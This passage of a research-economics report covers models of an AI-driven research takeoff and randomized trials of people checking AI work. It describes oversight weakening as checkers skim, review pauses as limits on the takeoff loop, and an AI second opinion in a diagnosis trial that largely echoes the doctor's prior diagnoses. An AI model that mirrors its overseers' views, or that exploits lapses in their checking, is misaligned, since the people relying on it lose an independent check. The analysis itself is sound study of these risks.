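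The four estimates are far apart, however. One tracks the computing power that open models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. On its own, it would put the returns at 1.36. Another counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, which would put the returns at about 0.1.

A takeoff with returns of 1.07 would also build slowly. Under Tadepalli's formula, the pace of progress would take about eight years to double, compared with about 14 months for returns of 1.9. Both figures assume that AI supplies nearly all the research labour, no work is duplicated, and efficiency starts out improving at today's rate.

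### From time horizons to automated tasks

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic sorted its research and development work into 378 categories but published only the totals. Tadepalli instead assumes that an AI model can do every task that takes a skilled person less time than the model's time horizon, and no task that takes longer. The automated share is then the fraction of working hours that people spend on tasks shorter than that horizon.

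Tadepalli estimates how working hours are spread over short and long tasks from the times people took on METR's test tasks. Above four hours, the remaining human share follows a simple rule:

Human share is proportional to (time horizon)^(−k)

With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon leaves people with 2^(−1.31), or 40%, of the work they had before. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year. A human share of 50% would fall to 20% after one doubling, 8% after two and about 4% after a year at that rate.

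Some of this progress came from growth in computing power, which a software-driven takeoff would not have. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. With only that part of the growth, the human share would fall from 50% to 16% in a year.

| k | Remaining human work automated per doubling | Human share after a year, starting at 50% | With software progress alone |
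|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 18% | 32% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 4% | 16% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 1% | 9% |

The central value of k depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task over one hour lowers it to 0.52. Records from open-source software developers give a k of 1.87.

At the central value, software progress halves the human share about 1.7 times a year, which doubles the human ceiling 4.3 times a year. Dividing 4.3 by the 1.24 doublings of staff gives Tadepalli's capability returns of 3.45, allowing for rounding. With a more pessimistic σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, the returns would be about 1.9, and capability still would not prevent a takeoff. If k were also 0.52, the returns would be just under 0.8, and capability would prevent one.

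### What if length is not what makes a task hard?

Tadepalli assumes that task length alone decides what AI can do, which removes jaggedness from the model. Jagged AI can succeed at a long task and fail at a short one, such as sending the emails that otto-SR could not send. In AI research, choosing which experiment to give a month of computing power might take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, the human share of the work would stop shrinking once only such tasks were left, however long the time horizon became.

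This would rule out a takeoff in Tadepalli's strict sense, because the human ceiling would stop rising, but research could still speed up a lot. If people always had to do 5% of the research tasks, and AI did the rest without limit, research capacity could reach about 2,200 times its original level at σ = 0.61, 72 times at σ = 0.3, and 20 times with σ near zero. These figures assume that every researcher is equally good at the remaining tasks, which seems unlikely if those tasks consist of deciding what to work on.

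METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR rated their messiness at 3.2 out of 16 on average. The time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is low for real work. Tadepalli points out that the time horizon for 80% success has grown just as fast, so the capability returns are unaffected. But until AI is reliable, someone has to find the failures, and the calculation leaves out that work.

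### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing every input at random from a range of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

The 49% is not the probability of a takeoff, because it depends partly on which estimates exist. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. For σ, for example, he treated every value between 0 and 0.83 as equally likely, although nobody has measured it for research tasks. The result also depends on the model being correct. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could prevent a takeoff. It includes AI that is better than the best people at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, and such AI could make a takeoff more likely.

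Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a takeoff occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. A takeoff occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli suggests that a government could limit efficiency to prevent a takeoff. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough in the model.

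### When the easy gains run out

In Tadepalli's model, the same kinds of tasks keep coming back, so AI that can do them keeps contributing. But researchers can make any particular improvement to an algorithm only once. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare these improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents pick cheaply but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. With h for the share of apples within the agents' reach, the equation is

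Apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Both search the lower branches, but only people search the upper ones.

Suppose people working alone would leave 37% of the apples after spending $1 million. Agents work ten times as fast per dollar but can reach only 60% of the tree. The company should spend its first $260,000 on agents, which leaves 44% of the apples. People alone would have needed about $811,000 to get that far. After that, agents find so few new apples that people pick more per dollar. Even unlimited spending on agents would leave 40% of the apples, and people alone could reach that point with $916,000.

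After people take over from the agents, they make progress at the same proportional rate as before the agents arrived. When a new model can reach 80% of the tree, agents quickly clear most of the newly reachable branches, and then people take over again. Each new model causes a jump in progress but doesn't permanently speed it up.

Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often and human discoveries open up new work for agents. They leave out the help AI gives people, which could speed up human research throughout.

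This model gives another reason why copies of an AI are not like extra staff. The first run of an agent may do as much as a person does in a week, but by the second run most of the easy improvements have already been made. A time horizon measured on untouched problems may therefore overstate what agents can add to code that other agents have already improved.

The examples from early 2026 fit the model fairly well. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to similar code over two days. About 20 of them helped, for a combined improvement of 11%, and Karpathy had missed all of these when working by hand. Models have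 improved a lot since then, so agents can probably find harder improvements now, but newer models could still run out of easy gains.

Agents could nevertheless keep progress going without people. Cunningham and Shetty put the condition in terms of time horizons. Each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to yield enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. In the apple-picking equations, this becomes

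f(h) × b > 1

f(h) is the density of apples at the height the agents have just reached, and b is how much taller the next generation grows for each apple picked. Let b be 2. If reaching one centimetre higher yields 0.6 apples, the next generation grows by 1.2 centimetres and the one after that by 1.44, as long as the apples stay that dense. If it yields 0.4 apples, the next generation grows by only 0.8 centimetres, and the process fades.

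The timing therefore depends on where the remaining improvements are. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where ideas are quick to test. They expect less from agents in the initial training of large models, because testing a change at full scale takes a long time. An improvement counts as "low" if it is easy for an agent, even if a person would find it hard, so their model allows for jaggedness.

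Nobody has directly measured the density of these improvements. In a METR (2026) note on a related set of models, two of its researchers call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

### How much of research must AI take over?

Benjamin Jones asks how much faster research could go at a given moment if the budget stayed the same. In the main example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, people do half the tasks, and σ is 0.5. The table shows the greatest possible speed-up if machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they do.

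| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now, while at 80% they need to become only ten times as productive.

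The speed-up shrinks if AI cannot replace the other machines. Laboratories need microscopes, centrifuges and buildings as well as intelligence. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and takes over no human ones, unlimited AI raises the pace of research 1.44-fold instead of 2.25-fold. Benjamin Jones therefore expects much larger gains in mathematics and software design than in drug development or particle physics.

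The value of 0.5 for σ comes from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That work compared teams of people with different abilities, so the estimate may not apply to AI working alongside people. The history of computing, described above, also points to a low σ.

Benjamin Jones concludes that the automated share matters more than how good AI is at its tasks, whereas Tadepalli considers efficiency the more likely obstacle. The two conclusions are compatible. At any given moment, a company gains little from making AI cheaper at tasks that no longer limit research, but Tadepalli is considering the following years and assumes that the automated share will keep rising as quickly as recent time horizons imply. If jaggedness stops that rise, Benjamin Jones's ceilings become the better guide.

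### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs little laboratory equipment, but its experiments compete for the same chips that run the AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether a million AI researchers could get by with the experiments that today's staff run. It covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, so the amount that companies bought per employee should show how easily it replaces research labour.

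They estimated σ between labour and computing power at 2.58, which would mean that more or better researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips. Because larger models may need larger experiments, they also estimated σ by counting experiments near the scale of each company's largest models instead of raw computing power, and got −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

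The same data can give opposite answers because the cost of a unit of computing power fell while the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The choice between the two decides whether a takeoff is plausible. Here are Whitfill and Wu's conditions in Tadepalli's notation, assuming that AI can replace human researchers completely:

| σ between researchers and computing power or experiments | Condition for a software-driven takeoff |
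|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

γ is the weight of computing power in research. The condition in the last row means that each discovery makes the next one easier. If that were true, human researchers alone could already produce explosive progress, so Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

Their data cannot show which row applies. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct record of computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the estimate near zero, because it implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

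Smaller experiments might relieve the shortage. If a run at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many. This is a one-time gain unless AI keeps getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already make such predictions from very small runs, but small runs may become less informative as the largest models grow.

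The result for efficiency also depends on whether research inputs include the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli reports an alternative measure that includes it and grows faster than staff numbers. Using this measure would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, below the threshold for a takeoff.

### Working in parallel and waiting for results

Even with plenty of chips, it may be hard to use a million researchers at once. The standard models allow for some duplicated work, but they set no limit on speed. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers always make progress a thousand times as fast. Philip Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have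 to identify, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore caps useful research at whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the ability to divide their work and combine the results. If that ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard results still hold. If it grows more slowly than their number but faster than technology in general, a takeoff still happens but builds more slowly. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

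AI agents doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since each can start with the same knowledge and read every experiment log. But they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies might overcome this by training AI models to think differently from one another. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Researchers have barely studied this question.

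Some steps, such as training a frontier model, cannot be divided because each stage depends on the one before. Training can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop. In many models, including Tadepalli's, the level of AI technology becomes infinite at a definite date if the conditions for a takeoff hold. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

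A minimum generation time rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but not an extremely fast takeoff. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times as good as the first, the third eight times as good as the second, and so on. After two years, AI would be about 69 billion times as good as at the start, by whatever measure the model uses. Companies may also shorten the time between improvements by updating an existing AI model instead of training a new one from scratch.

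Oversight could also set a minimum time for each loop. If people spent a month reviewing each model before it helped to build the next, the loop could run at most 12 times a year. Ord lists compulsory pauses and limits on monthly capability gains among the possible restrictions. But like other human oversight, the review would hold a company back more as everything else sped up. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to find problems in it.

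### What each model treats as scarce

| Model | What is scarce | What it implies for timing |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI labour per unit of computing power and, less often, tasks that AI can do | Takeoff can begin before full automation, but builds slowly if returns are only 1.07 |
| Cunningham and Shetty | Improvements within the agents' reach | A jump with each new model; lasting acceleration only if enough improvements lie just above the agents' current reach |
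| Benjamin Jones | Research tasks that AI cannot do | No tenfold speed-up until AI takes over more than half of human research tasks |
| Whitfill and Wu | Computing power for experiments, if large models need large experiments | Takeoff implausible without more chips if σ is below 1; otherwise it depends on the returns to research |
| Trammell | The ability to use many researchers at once | A slower takeoff, or faster progress that does not keep accelerating |
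| Ord | Time to complete each round of the loop | Progress can be extremely fast, but not infinite unless the generation time shrinks towards zero |
| Davidson and colleagues | New ideas, unless feedback between sectors is strong enough | Runaway growth within six years in a simple simulation |

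## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Most of the models so far assume that people can tell which parts of a job AI does badly and fix them. Researchers can test this with a randomized trial. Because people are given the AI at random, a clear difference between the groups comes from the AI and not from the kind of person who likes using it. Such a trial can show whether people notice where the AI fails. If the researchers also run the AI by itself on the same work, they can see whether people working with AI do better than either people or the AI alone. Many trials only compare people who have AI with people who don't. That is enough for a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge anyway, but it can't show whether the doctor adds anything to the AI.

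### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who introduced the idea of a jagged frontier, tested it in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of the steps and worked 25% faster. Human graders scored their answers 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. Consultants who had done worse on an earlier task gained the most.

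The other half advised an imaginary chief executive on which brand had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 got it wrong if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and the files. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training. The gap between the two AI groups may be due to chance, but the training evidently didn't help. The AI users took 26 to 31 minutes instead of 38, and graders found their recommendations more coherent, so a manager skimming the reports might well have preferred the wrong ones.

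The researchers designed the brand task to make GPT-4 fail, so the result doesn't measure how often AI misleads people at work. Most of the consultants who used GPT-4 still reached the right answer, so they partly filled its gap. They did better than the AI would have done alone but worse than colleagues without AI.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge whether AI is saving them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

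Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers didn't have to use the AI even when the coin flip allowed it, so someone who knew where it would slow them down could have avoided the loss by doing those tasks by hand. Becker and colleagues accordingly list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. They also found that the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and lost more time on tasks they knew well, where the AI lacked knowledge they had gained over the years. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster.

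The result applies to experts working on large, mature projects with tools from early 2025. A newcomer to the same code might have saved time with those tools. The result also gives a lasting reason to be cautious about surveys, because people can use AI for weeks and still be wrong about whether it helps them at all.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

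| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of person and AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

Two tasks from one research team show why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People sorting bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, and per 1,000 photographs they corrected 170 more of its answers than they made wrong. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Per 1,000 reviews, they made 40 more of its answers wrong than they corrected, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave.

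If the person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. The bird pairs came close to that limit, while the hotel pairs were far below it. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a team solves every problem that one of its members could have solved alone. That requires someone to recognise the right answer, and a person little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't do that. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that people who are better at the task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

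These experiments are mostly about second-guessing, which is only one kind of human gap-filling. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those pairs beat the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.22, but with so few results this could easily be chance. The meta-analysis also excluded tasks that the person or the AI couldn't do alone, so we can learn little from it about a case like otto-SR, where a person would send the emails that the AI could not.

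Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been an early sign of improvement, but the loss reappears in a larger update. For that update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and read the newer experiments on generative AI. In 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outliers.

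In the update, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. This fits the idea that people add more by doing what the AI can't than by redoing what it can. But the experiments weren't randomly assigned to divide the work or not, so other differences between them may explain the result. The researchers also checked only a small sample of the agents' work, 30 papers at each stage.

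Practice with feedback may help people judge when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in most of the experiments, people were never told whether their decisions had been right. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the pairs tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone, but they tended to do worse when people got explanations without feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people learn that it was wrong only from the outcome, which in many jobs they don't see for months.

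### Doctors with an AI colleague

Medicine has some of the most direct comparisons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases to diagnose, with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

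In a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases but changed how doctors and the AI worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Of the 70 doctors in the trial, some saw the AI's view first, and others gave their own answers first and then revised them.

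| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

How doctors work with the AI seems to matter a great deal, although this comparison is between two trials with different doctors. Even with the better design, doctors using the AI averaged 85% and the AI alone averaged 87%, so there was no sign that the doctors improved the AI's score, and the difference is too small to show that they lowered it. Among doctors who answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12.

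When the doctor went first, the AI also tended to agree with the doctor. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first, and the same would apply to an AI that helps people oversee other AI if they tell it their view before asking for its own.

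Other trials deliberately gave people bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT's normal recommendations on six cases and scored 85% on average. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases and averaged 73%. If they did as well as the first group on the three sound cases, they scored only about 62% on the other three. This tendency to accept a machine's answer against the evidence is called automation bias. Like METR's programmers with their tools, the doctors could have ignored the recommendations.

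The person's skill also changes the result. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law exams in which the weakest students gained enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it.

### When checking lowers accuracy

A person who checks an AI's answers can fix wrong ones, but can also spoil right ones. Let p be the share of answers that the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong answers that the checker fixes, and f the share of its right answers that the checker changes to wrong ones. Then

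Accuracy after checking = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c

Checking raises accuracy only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p). For example, a checker might fix half of the wrong answers and spoil 5% of the right ones. The table shows how this checker would change the results for 1,000 answers as the AI improves.

| AI alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
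| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 48 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 5 | 50 | 94.6% |

The checker is equally good in every row. But once the AI's accuracy passes about 91%, so few wrong answers are left that the checker spoils more answers than they fix. At 99% accuracy, a checker who fixes half of the errors is useful only if they spoil no more than about one right answer in 200.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. At 99%, checking would still be worthwhile if each fix did more than ten times as much good as a spoiled answer did harm. That might be so when the checker catches a missed cancer and the spoiled answers only lead to an extra scan. Some mistakes can also be proved. A checker who finds that a legal citation doesn't exist is unlikely to be wrong, so f is close to zero. Checking is most likely to do harm in judgement calls, where the checker has only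 an opinion to set against the AI's.

An experiment with radiologists produced numbers close to the threshold. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below combines the radiologists' results for correct and wrong ratings in that 28-to-12 proportion.

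| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggested ratings were right 70% of the time. A radiologist who accepted all of them would therefore have been more accurate than the two less experienced groups and almost as accurate as the most experienced group. The less experienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

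### Why checkers stop looking

A checker who stops looking at answers avoids making correct ones wrong but also fixes no errors. If the checker in the earlier table examined only one answer in five, accuracy in the last row would rise from 94.6% to 98.1%. But inattention does harm when the checker could have caught the errors.

Checking AI work less carefully often starts as a sensible use of time. Suppose that a careful check takes three minutes and finds half of all faults, and that each fault it finds saves an hour of repairs later. If 20% of the AI's work is faulty, the check saves six minutes of repair time on average. At 10% it saves only the three minutes it takes, and at 2% it saves 36 seconds. A busy person will start to skim. They then find fewer faults, which makes the AI look even better, and nothing corrects this impression until a fault causes trouble. *The inattentional gap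 in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises human factors literature that describes the same pattern, in which people pay less attention to channels that a machine already handles.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates this effect in a test that seems to have used AI models as the reviewers. When 30% of the drafts were faulty and the reviewers knew it, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the fault rate at 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Fewer reviewers checked at 3%, but those who did were as sceptical as at 30%. By the test's own accounting, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later.

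*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters using a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and judged them less well than recruiters using a deliberately flawed one. Psychologists have also long known that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare (the low-prevalence effect).

People miss many of the errors in AI output. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The earlier example of oversight assumed that a human checker caught 80 of 100 faulty reports. At the doctors' rate, the checker would miss about 70. Real errors may be even harder to catch, since tests with planted errors can overstate how well checkers perform.

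Jagged AI makes the problem worse because its errors cluster. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 950 are routine and 50 are unusual. The AI gets 1% of the routine ones wrong and 40% of the unusual ones, for a total of about 30 errors. A checker who knows only that the AI is 97% accurate will probably skim everything. A checker who knew which 50 were unusual could read only those and have a chance of catching about 20 of the errors. Human gap-filling depends on knowing where the AI is likely to fail, and the consultants in the brand task didn't know that.

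Few experiments have tested people working with AI that makes as few mistakes on routine work as the best models now do. In the trials above in which researchers planted errors, the AI was wrong in about a third to a half of cases. How often AI errors escape human review is also unknown in AI research, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

### People who refuse to work without AI

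Trials are also getting harder to run. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable because too many people avoided working without AI.

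Some programmers refused to take part, and METR probably made more of them unwilling by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another didn't complete any of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

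A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 80% on half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 40%. If the programmer withholds 40 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps, the trial covers only ten of those and all 50 others, and it finds a saving of 13%. Random assignment makes that estimate valid for the 60 tasks in the trial, but not for all 100.

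METR therefore thinks the true gains were probably larger than measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a saving of 6% across all tasks in the data and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. So by late 2025 programmers may have had some idea of where AI was useful, though the difference is small.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks the researchers choose, and designs in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. But a person who won't give up AI for one task is even less likely to give it up for a month. Without good trials, researchers use records of output instead. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, based on an eightfold rise in the code its staff merged each day. The estimate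 assumes that each line is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

### Short tasks, old models and unchanged jobs

The diagnosis cases took doctors ten to twelve minutes each, the brand task took consultants about half an hour, and METR's first set of tasks took two hours on average. A doctor can check a ten-minute case by redoing it, which is impractical for a program that an agent spent all night writing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Short trials may therefore make human checking look more effective than it would be on long projects. But they also leave out some of what people contribute, such as remembering what a client asked for months ago or asking a patient another question. Most medical trials use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot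 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, so someone has already decided which facts matter.

The consulting experiment and both of the diagnosis trials with an AI-alone comparison used versions of GPT-4, which newer models far outperform. Medical Economics reports a test in which OpenAI's o3, now also an old model, put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists managed 15.9% on a subset of them. The particular failures in the older trials have probably gone. But human checking is now less likely to help, because a better AI leaves people fewer errors to fix and more right answers to wrongly change. Epocrates describes a commentary arguing that AI alone may soon beat both doctors and doctor-AI pairs under the doctor's control at five basic mental tasks in medicine. Two of its four authors have commercial stakes in autonomous care, but the trials so far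 partly support the prediction for diagnosis from written cases.

Almost all of these experiments added AI to a job designed for people and measured the result within hours or weeks. In the chain model described earlier, much of the gain comes only after a firm rearranges the work, so these trials probably underestimate what a reorganised team could do. A better test would randomly assign whole teams, give them several months to redesign their work, and run the AI alone on the same projects, though the teams' model would probably be outdated by the end of the trial.

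## Records from AI companies and workplaces

Records of work inside AI companies avoid several limits of these trials. Staff there use the newest models for hours at a time and have spent the past year reorganising their work around AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such records in 2026. Neither company assigned AI to staff at random, so the records show what people and agents do together, but not what the same people would have done without agents.

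### More agent hours than human hours

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. With an eight-hour workday, that is 24.8 hours of agent runtime per human workday (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. At Anthropic, agents ran for six hours for every hour employees worked by August, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). That ratio counts only interactive agents and compares them with employees in general, so the two ratios don't show which company uses agents more.

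An hour of agent runtime can produce much more or much less than an hour of human work. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend a night waiting for a training run to finish. OpenAI's total also includes the runtime of sub-agents that other agents launch. If each agent-hour were equal to one human hour, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff provide alone. Research would then speed up by at most that factor, and by less if agents couldn't do the tasks most short of labour.

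Spending on agents has risen quickly too. In January, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. A second OpenAI report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts top users at up to $23,000 a day. These sums measure how much the researchers use agents, but not what the work is worth, because the researchers don't pay the bill.

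### How often the agents succeed

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent read the records of past sessions and judge whether the researcher's task had succeeded. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. If, for example, agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and people intervened in 55% of the successes, the agents would have completed only 27% of the tasks without help.

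The November figures cover work that agents finished unaided. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026), up from 23% in March. The rate varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which means watching for problems and getting the run back on track, but only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

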